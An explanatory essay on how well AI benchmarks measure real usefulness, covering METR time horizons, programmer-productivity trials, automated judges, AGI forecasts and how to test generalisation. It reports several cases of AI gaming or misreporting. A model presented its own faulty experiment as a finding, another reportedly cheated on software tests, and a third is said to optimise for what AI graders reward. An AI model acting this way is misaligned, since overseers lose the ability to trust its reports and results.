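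GDPval is now less informative about the newest models. OpenAI has moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Outsiders can't compare that gain with the earlier 74% or check the tasks.

Even a score of 74% does not mean that a company could hand over 74% of the work. OpenAI estimated that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than experts, which is about four minutes for a seven-hour task. But someone has to check the result. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that experts took about an hour per question to grade the answers. If checking also takes an hour, and a person redoes the 26% of tasks on which the model's work is worse, a seven-hour task takes about 2.9 hours on average. That is a little over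 twice as fast as doing everything by hand, which is still a large gain.

### When a machine does the checking

Companies could avoid much of this cost if a model could judge the work. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index. Its automated judge inspected both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. The researchers adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about older models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%, then used it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% passed by people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

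In one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but a judge that can't operate the software reliably may look only at the picture.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be good enough for comparing them, but not for estimating how much of their work a client would accept. METR found the same kind of error in SWE-bench's automatic tests, and the error may get worse if developers train models to score well with such judges. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is already very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

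### Work at one research institute

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of models on Epoch AI's own work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. The researchers marked the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. The requirements also differ in difficulty, and the models may have met mostly the easy ones.

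The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The code may have worked, but the conclusion was wrong, and a reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed it.

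Epoch AI has tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. These results come from a single small organisation whose staff wrote the tasks and set the pass mark, and research on AI is not typical office work. But the staff know what they need, so the test avoids one weakness of most benchmarks.

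Such a test can also fail to show progress until a model crosses the threshold. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the institute has now partly automated that step. A model that improves from meeting 65% of the requirements to 90% may save hardly any labour if a person still has to check everything, but the last few percentage points could then save a great deal.

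### Whether programmers work faster

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to give people real work and see whether AI helps them finish sooner. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help.

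METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Together they did more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

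Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't prove that AI saved time. METR believes it probably did, and that the experiment underestimated the effect because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

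An experiment underestimates how much time AI saves if programmers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer excludes 25 of the tasks AI speeds up, only 25 of the remaining 75 benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people who were reluctant to work without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so their reported hours are hard to interpret.

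In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) analysed the published data and found a time saving of 6% for the whole sample. The saving rose to 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and to 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain most. Assuming that half the tasks and programmers were missing from the data, and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains, TFD estimated the true saving at about 20%. This is a rough guess that deliberately leans towards large savings, but even 20% would be too low if the missing tasks included many like the one that AI cut from 20 hours to two.

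Time per task doesn't measure which tasks people choose or how well they do them. A few participants told METR that they now chose tasks that suited AI, and that the quality of their work depended on whether they used it. Finishing more tasks is worth little if the tasks are less important. Counts of activity have the same limitation. METR notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers recorded on the code-hosting site GitHub, which shows that people use it widely but not how many of those changes were worth making.

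### Four explanations for the remaining gap

One reason models that score so well don't do more of the world's work may be that they still lack some of the necessary abilities. This is the best explanation for most failures on the Remote Labor Index, where the brief was complete and the model had the files, the software and plenty of time. Scale Labs found at launch that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Epoch AI's results also suggest that models lack abilities needed for work that requires judgement. But these weaknesses can shrink quickly, as the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% shows.

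The time spent checking AI work matters most when the work looks right but isn't. A floor plan with a wrong measurement takes longer to reject than a blank page. The extra work also tends to fall on someone other than the person who saved time by using AI. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 US workers by Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp. Forty percent had received poor AI-generated work in the past month, which they or a colleague then had to redo. The survey's estimate of lost productivity was $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per worker. That is probably too little to cancel out a large gain elsewhere.

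Models may also lack context, such as a company's policies, what a client disliked last time, or which of five similar files is the current one. Most benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they supply exactly what the model needs. APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law, puts the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham give its best score in February 2026 as 30%, far below GDPval's 74%. They also note that its makers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so the irrelevant files may explain only part of the difference. More context doesn't always help. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model still produced a cluttered chart that showed too much.

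Finally, firms may be slow to adopt tools that already work. They have to change their procedures, train staff, and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects adoption to be easier in software than in regulated industries or physical work. Slow adoption could explain why the economy changes more slowly than the results on useful tasks would suggest. It can't explain why models fail in METR's, Epoch AI's or the Remote Labor Index's tests, since the researchers there are already using the models.

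People seem to adopt AI quickly where adoption is easy. Programmers went from being slower with AI to refusing paid work without it in about a year, and Epoch AI began to automate its chart-making once a model could do it. This suggests that AI's lack of ability and the effort of checking its work limit its use in many tasks more than habit does, at least in organisations keen on AI. The same may not be true of hospitals and law firms.

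Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with perfect scores on tests of this kind would change jobs without replacing them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking work, as programmers already do. If so, AI could become very useful while most occupations continue to exist, and a count of fully automated jobs would miss most of its value.

### What revenue and profit can show

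People often cite AI companies' revenue as evidence that models are useful. In one respect it is better evidence than a benchmark score, because customers can stop paying. A customer who renews a subscription after a year of checking and repairing a model's work presumably thinks it was worth the trouble. But revenue also includes trials that never lead to regular use and purchases by managers who are afraid of falling behind. It can't show which tasks the models did well, or whether the buyers were right about the benefit.

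Profits at firms that use AI are a more direct measure of the final result, but they can stay flat even when the models are very useful. Suppose two translation companies each cut their costs by 30% with AI. If they compete on price, they may soon pass the savings on to their customers, and their profits will hardly change. A firm may also spend its early savings on software and reorganisation, or the effect may be too small to separate from everything else that affected profits that year.

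If AI companies have high revenue but the businesses that buy their tools have flat profits, the tools could be disappointing and the businesses slow to notice, or the tools could work and competition could be passing the gains on to the businesses' own customers. Prices and output can help distinguish between these explanations. If AI makes translation cheaper, customers should pay less per page or order more pages, but if translators spend the time they save on repairing bad drafts, neither should change much.

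## From fast benchmark progress to short timelines

The fourth premise is that the trend in scores shows when very capable AI will arrive. Most benchmarks can't support this premise, because their scores stop at 100% and the tests that replace them use different scales. Time horizons have no upper limit, and METR's chart of them has become central to the debate. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors searching the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or running out.

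### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

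p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in hours, a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The curve crosses 50% at t = 2^(a/b). In the earlier example, the model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, so a = 2.2 and b = 0.6, which gives the 50% time horizon of about 13 hours.

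A time horizon measures difficulty, so a 13-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 13 hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 13-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 13-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

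Anyone who needs more reliable work has to accept shorter tasks. In the example above, the 80% time horizon is only 2.6 hours, and the 99% horizon is about four minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### How fast time horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. People now often quote a doubling time of four months.

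The figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) give different doubling times depending on which models one compares. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the second doubling time could be anywhere between two and five months.

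The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. On five tasks, one extra success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. METR therefore labels all values above 16 hours as unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 11 hours or over 270, depending only on how METR treated cheating.

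Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

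Some critics, including Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*, object to measuring a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it. One task in METR's set, a payment system with rules for time zones and currencies, took experts almost 24 hours. A job like that can take a long time because it has many details, even if no single step is very hard. METR partly guards against this by excluding work that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

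Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks rarely penalise mistakes or involve working with others. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hired lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. If the true times were all half as long, every time horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models could improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

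### Gaps in level and gaps in growth

To turn time horizons into a date for very capable AI, a forecaster has to choose a target horizon, and the chart cannot show which target is right. If the target is a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time gives May 2027 and a seven-month one gives May 2028. If the target is a working year (2,000 hours), the dates become August 2028 and June 2030.

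The forecaster also has to decide how measured horizons relate to useful ones. A useful horizon is the length of real job a model can do well enough for someone to want the result. Useful horizons may be shorter than measured ones by a constant factor (a gap in level), or they may grow more slowly (a gap in growth). The illustrative numbers in this table assume a measured horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months.

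| Target | Measured horizon gets there | If useful horizons are a quarter as long | If useful horizons start equal but double every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | after 8 months | after 16 months | after 16 months |
| 192 hours | after 16 months | after 24 months | after 32 months |
| 768 hours | after 24 months | after 32 months | after 48 months |

A factor of four is two doublings, so the gap in level delays every target by eight months. The gap in growth causes the same delay at 48 hours, but the delay then keeps increasing. Someone who only knew when useful work reached 48 hours could not tell which gap caused the delay.

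Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% mainly lowers the time horizon without changing how fast it grows, since METR finds similar trends for both. In the example with a 13-hour horizon, the stricter requirement shortens the horizon by a factor of five and delays each target by about nine months. Other differences in level could be far larger, because METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at four months each.

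### Which gap the evidence supports

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons differed widely between domains but followed similar exponential trends, which suggests that the domains differ mainly in level. However, the data were less reliable than for software, and they came from benchmarks, so they don't measure how fast models improve at work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

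The evidence that usefulness is growing more slowly than benchmark scores is mostly indirect. The share of AI-written code that maintainers would accept has risen more slowly than the share that passes tests, but chance could account for the difference. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, judged that AI had become much more impressive but not proportionally more useful, though it calls its judgements subjective.

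In its November update, METR tested judgement directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, when models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both findings can hold if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be something the staff would use. They show that the models' judgement lags but is improving. A few grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, however, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

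There is therefore good evidence for a gap in level, at least for work without automatic scoring. A gap in growth is plausible but unproven, and long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to it than to the gap in level.

### The sceptics' arguments and their record

*The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), by Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, gives a general reason to distrust short timelines. It argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. People once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, because the only known chess players were human. Programs then learned to play well by searching through possible moves, and their success turned out to be little help in predicting when general AI would arrive. Similarly, engineers had to get self-driving cars to stay in their lane before they could find out how much trouble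 windblown rubbish and fire crews would cause. Newman expected human-level AI to take decades.

He also pointed out that the tasks language models succeeded at in 2023 needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and that a person could have done each in a few minutes without going back to revise. Models have since passed the limit on time and revision, as they now work through software problems that take people hours. The limit on background knowledge has held up better, since METR still compares its tasks to the work of a new hire. Nobody can check the prediction of "decades" yet, and the argument is compatible with any score a model achieves, because the goal could always turn out to be further away. The argument is a good reason to widen the range of a forecast, but it doesn't tell us which later date to choose.

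*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argued more specifically in 2024 that if language models can't reason about new problems, and neither scale nor added tools can fix this, then very capable AI needs at least one breakthrough. Forecasters can't predict when a breakthrough will happen by extrapolating a trend.

The essay's author gave a 75% chance that models would keep improving on ARC puzzles and block-stacking problems as they grew. The author also gave a 75% chance that models of the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generation, with simple programming tools, would solve 85% of ARC puzzles. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the first ARC test. The author put the chance that language models with tools would become capable of original AI research at 65%. After o1-preview succeeded on the block-stacking problems, the author became less sceptical and published revised estimates.

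The most detailed sceptical forecast is Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He argued that models can solve the problems whose solutions are in their training data, and closely similar ones. He expected reinforcement learning to make them reliable tools for fixed kinds of task, but thought they would fail badly elsewhere. He thought language models would become very useful tools by the 2030s without becoming general AI, which would need a different approach and might take another 5 to 15 years.

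His record on mathematics is mixed. He was too optimistic about FrontierMath, which he mostly expected models to beat by the end of 2025. They didn't beat its hardest tier until September 2026. He also doubted that AI would "solve" mathematics as a whole, and added that his other predictions might fail if it did. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports that AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that formal proof checkers had confirmed the results. AI hasn't solved mathematics, but it has made more progress than he seems to have expected.

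Ruthenis was most wrong about long tasks. He thought models had hardly improved since GPT-3.5 at staying on course, and mentioned game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. A month later, Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

Some of his predictions are hard to judge. He expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". Scores did jump, but whether the jumps mean anything is disputed, and GPT-6 Astra's success on hidden games makes "meaningless" difficult to defend. His claim that models would remain weaker where no program can check the answer still looks right, but "fail badly" was too strong for tasks close to the training data.

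In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus, another prominent sceptic, reports that by his own marking, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. He also predicts that artificial general intelligence will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Someone who expects it in 2029 would make the same prediction, so each year without it will be weak evidence for his view of how models work.

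### Why narrow models might still arrive early

One reply to the sceptics is that models don't need to generalise far if developers train them on every kind of task that matters. Training on one task also improves performance on similar tasks, so developers need fewer training tasks than there are jobs.

Feedback is hard to get. A program can mark thousands of coding attempts in an hour, but a research director may need a year to find out whether a new direction was worth pursuing. A company can try many directions at once, but each trial still takes a year and is expensive. Past decisions could provide some training examples, but records rarely show what would have happened if the director had chosen differently.

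Better training exercises may also be part of the existing trend. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that AI companies constantly move effort towards whatever works best, and that the trend already reflects this. If they spend more on exercises, they spend less on something else that was probably almost as good. On this view, better exercises would help keep the doubling time at four months but would not shorten it.

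A different reply is that models only have to become good at AI research, which may depend mostly on abilities that are easy to measure. A program can check whether a change makes training faster or lowers the prediction error. Models that were excellent at this might find a better learning method, which could produce AI with judgement even if they lacked judgement themselves. But someone still has to decide which results matter, and METR's evaluation-design task suggests that models are not yet good at similar decisions.

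Defenders of short timelines also point to the forecasters' record. Cotra chose ten milestones in January 2026, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year and five with a 20% chance. By August she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Models were still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she attributes to poor reliability and judgement. She warns that she picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

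### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

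In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.) If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. Most of the help came from models working as research assistants, with people in control. This fits Ruthenis's prediction that models would raise productivity as tools, though the gain is larger than his tone suggests he expected.

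Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% and the speed-up depends on three unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in pace. The result still surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

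The pace comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it measures progress on benchmarks. If useful ability is growing more slowly than scores, practical progress could be accelerating less than progress on the index. The index also has no natural unit, so the result assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews. It could still be consistent with a speed-up of 1.9 times. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the whole process would only be twice as fast, so going faster than that would require AI to take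 over more of the remaining work.

A faster pace will sustain itself only if AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models makes research 1.4 times as fast and the next generation requires 1.2 times as much work. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 10.3 and the one after that 8.8. If each new generation requires 1.6 times as much work instead, the generations take 12, 13.7 and 15.7 months, and progress slows down despite the help from AI. We can't tell from METR's estimate of the past year's speed-up which case applies. METR found no sign of serious bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

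An earlier METR experiment shows how far models were from replacing researchers on one measurable problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and calculated, for each model, the budget above which a person gets more improvement for the money. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models started from a version that people had already improved about 77 times, which left few easy gains, and newer models may do better.

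### What current forecasts disagree about

Published forecasts often use the same term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), for different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
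| Metaculus, February 2026 | A general AI system exists | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Someone finds a different approach that leads to general AI | Roughly 2030 to 2040 |

Alexander's numbers come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The Metaculus numbers come from *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, which counts about 2,000 forecasters on that site. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, rather than giving a probability for each year. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings are several months ahead of that scenario, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

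Ruthenis and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about generalisation. Ruthenis expects skills from reinforcement learning to generalise little beyond the training tasks, so that better scores never lead to a system that can run research by itself. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck between faster research today and fully automated research.

Other forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, so two people who agree completely about how well language models generalise could still give dates years apart. A system that could automate AI research but not handle an angry client might start recursive self-improvement and still fall short of Alexander's 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Metaculus's best-known question on general AI even requires robotics, because the system must assemble a complicated model car.

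Computation is another source of disagreement. METR found that computation did not cause the recent acceleration, but the underlying trend may still depend on having more of it. AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. When spending growth slows, time horizons may take longer to double, however well the models generalise. Forecasters who expect this slowdown around 2030 often put more probability on the years before it than on those just after.

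Adoption matters only for forecasts about jobs or economic growth. A system that nobody had yet adopted would meet Alexander's definition. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that her forecasts for 2025 had overestimated benchmark scores somewhat and underestimated AI companies' revenue by a lot. This is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate real-world usefulness.

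## How to test whether an ability is narrow

Much of the disagreement about timelines stems from disagreement about how far models' abilities generalise. Ordinary benchmark scores rarely settle that question, but a test designed to measure generalisation can do better. It takes more planning, though most of the steps are simple.

### What any benchmark needs

Bean and colleagues end their review of 445 benchmarks with a checklist in eight parts:

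1. Define the ability, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any component abilities separately.
2. Keep other abilities, such as producing a required answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent everything the definition covers, and check their quality.
4. If the tasks come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
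5. Check for contamination and hold some tasks back.
6. Report the number of tasks and the uncertainty in the scores, and compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the ability being tested or from something else.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring are evidence for the ability.

The review doesn't require every benchmark to meet every point on the checklist, but it suggests that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist with a reason for each item they skipped. Testing for narrow generalisation also requires defining what counts as a new task and finding out how hard the new tasks are for people. Only 32.4% of the articles in the review compared models with a human baseline.

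### State the claim and the tasks it covers

The claim that a model can plan is too vague to test. A better claim is that the model can write a weekly staff rota for up to 20 people that obeys up to ten written rules. A program can check whether a rota breaks a rule, and office workers can write rotas under the same rules for comparison.

The claim covers every rota problem of that size that an employer might plausibly set, but the test can include only a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which estimates performance on a broader population of similar questions (as explained by ExecutiveGov). If a model solves 180 of 200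 rota problems, its benchmark accuracy is 90%. Its generalised accuracy could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%, because a different 200 problems might have been easier or harder.

Keller and colleagues' statistical models also estimate the difficulty of each question. But no statistical method can extend a result from rotas to a kind of problem that was missing from the sample, so the tester has to try that kind too.

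### Decide in advance what is new

The tester should write down which tasks count as new before running the model. Otherwise, a sceptic can label every task it fails as new and every task it solves as familiar, and the ability will always look narrow.

To test the rota claim, the tester could build three sets of problems. The familiar set has hospital and shop rotas in their usual wording. The altered set has the same problems with the names, layout and order of the rules changed. The new set has problems about which crops a farmer should plant in which fields, also with written rules. A lower score on the altered set than on the familiar set suggests shallow generalisation. If the model does well on the altered set but badly on the crop problems, its ability is probably narrow.

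*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) uses a similar design to study how models learn words. Eighty of its items test nouns from the training data, 200 test nouns the model has never seen, and 80 put words into new kinds of sentence. For the unseen nouns, the model has to pick the right shape word over another shape word, so it can't succeed just by learning that shape words are common in that position.

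One new set shows whether performance drops, but not how quickly it drops as tasks become less familiar. To measure that, the tester could add film-shoot rotas, which resemble the familiar problems more than crop plans do, and wedding seating plans, which may resemble them less.

### Make the new tasks equally hard

If the new problems are harder, the model may do worse on them even if it generalises well. The tester can give each crop problem the same number of rules and valid solutions as a rota problem, but some differences in difficulty are hard to see.

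*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests whether models can still recognise correct grammar when the words are rare. A model sees two sentences, such as "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced", and should prefer the first, because "flounce" doesn't take an object. On the kinds of grammar where the models did worse, accuracy fell from 90.0% with common words to 83.3% with very rare ones.

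This is not clear evidence of shallow generalisation, because people also did worse with very rare words. Three native English speakers judged a sample of the sentences, and when they gave an answer, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. They could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words. If undecided pairs count as errors, human accuracy fell from about 82% to 59%.

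When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people chose the intended answer, the models' drop shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. Unclear items therefore explain only some of the drop. White and Arase warn against comparing the human and model percentages directly, because they come from different sets of responses. The sentences with rare words were also not matched one by one to those with common words.

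### Test people on every set

People should also attempt the familiar, altered and new problems, to show how much harder the altered and new ones are for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used this design with analogy puzzles. On simple puzzles, people did well on every variant, while three of OpenAI's GPT models got much worse when the puzzles changed. Another kind of alteration made little difference to people or models. Reporting only the most damaging of many alterations would make the models look more fragile than they were. These models are now outdated, but the design is still useful.

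*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what testers should report about the people they compare with models: their number, qualifications, recruitment and resources, and any differences between the human test and the model's. These details can change the result. For example, an experienced ward manager may be much better at hospital rotas than at crop plans, while an office worker who has done neither may find them equally hard. People also get tired or improve with practice during a long session, whereas a model normally starts each problem afresh. Giving people the sets in random order keeps fatigue and practice from affecting one set more than another.

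### Keep the conditions the same

The same version of the model should attempt every set, with the same harness, number of attempts and budget. A comparison between a familiar and a new set is uninformative if a different version took each. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

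A test can be unfair even when every problem set has the same token limit. A model may fail the new problems only because they take more tokens than the limit allows, as with the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The limit should be high enough for every set, and the tester should report how many runs reached it.

The answer format can cause a similar problem, since a model may know the standard layout of a rota but not of a crop plan. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and letting the model try again if only the format is wrong.

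### Score the result and the process

A program can check whether the final rota breaks any rules. The tester should also look at how the model produced it, because the model may have found the answers in a file instead of planning the rota. If the work is meant to be used, the people who need it should judge it too, as the maintainers did with code.

Wrong answers can also show which ability is weak. If most failures on crop problems come from mixing up two fields with similar names, the model may plan well but misread the names. The tester can check by giving the fields clearly different names and running the problems again.

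A model's written reasoning helps explain its errors, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Changing the problem is often a better check. If the tester removes a rule that prevented the best plan and the model still gives its old answer, it was probably not using that rule.

### Calculate the gap

The generalisation gap is the familiar score minus the new score. The human-adjusted gap is the model's drop minus the human drop:

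human-adjusted gap = (model familiar − model new) − (human familiar − human new)

Suppose the test produces these invented results, with 200 separate trials behind each of the four scores:

| | Rotas (familiar) | Crop plans (new) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| People | 92% | 91% | 1 point |

The generalisation gap is 12 points and the human-adjusted gap is 11. Each score p has a variance of p(1 − p)/200. The four variances add up, so the standard error of the adjusted gap is:

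√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 200] ≈ 0.046

This is 4.6 points, and the 95% interval is 11 plus or minus 1.96 × 4.6, or roughly 2 to 20 points.

The interval doesn't include zero, so this is fairly good evidence that the model's performance fell more than people's did when the problems changed. The true difference could be trivial or large. The model still solved 78% of the crop problems, so it can do more than plan rotas.

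The gap doesn't explain why the model did worse. If it scored 89% on the altered rotas, changes in wording and layout are probably not the reason, whereas a score of 79% would suggest that they are. The result also doesn't show how well the model would handle wedding seating or whether it is useful to a farmer.

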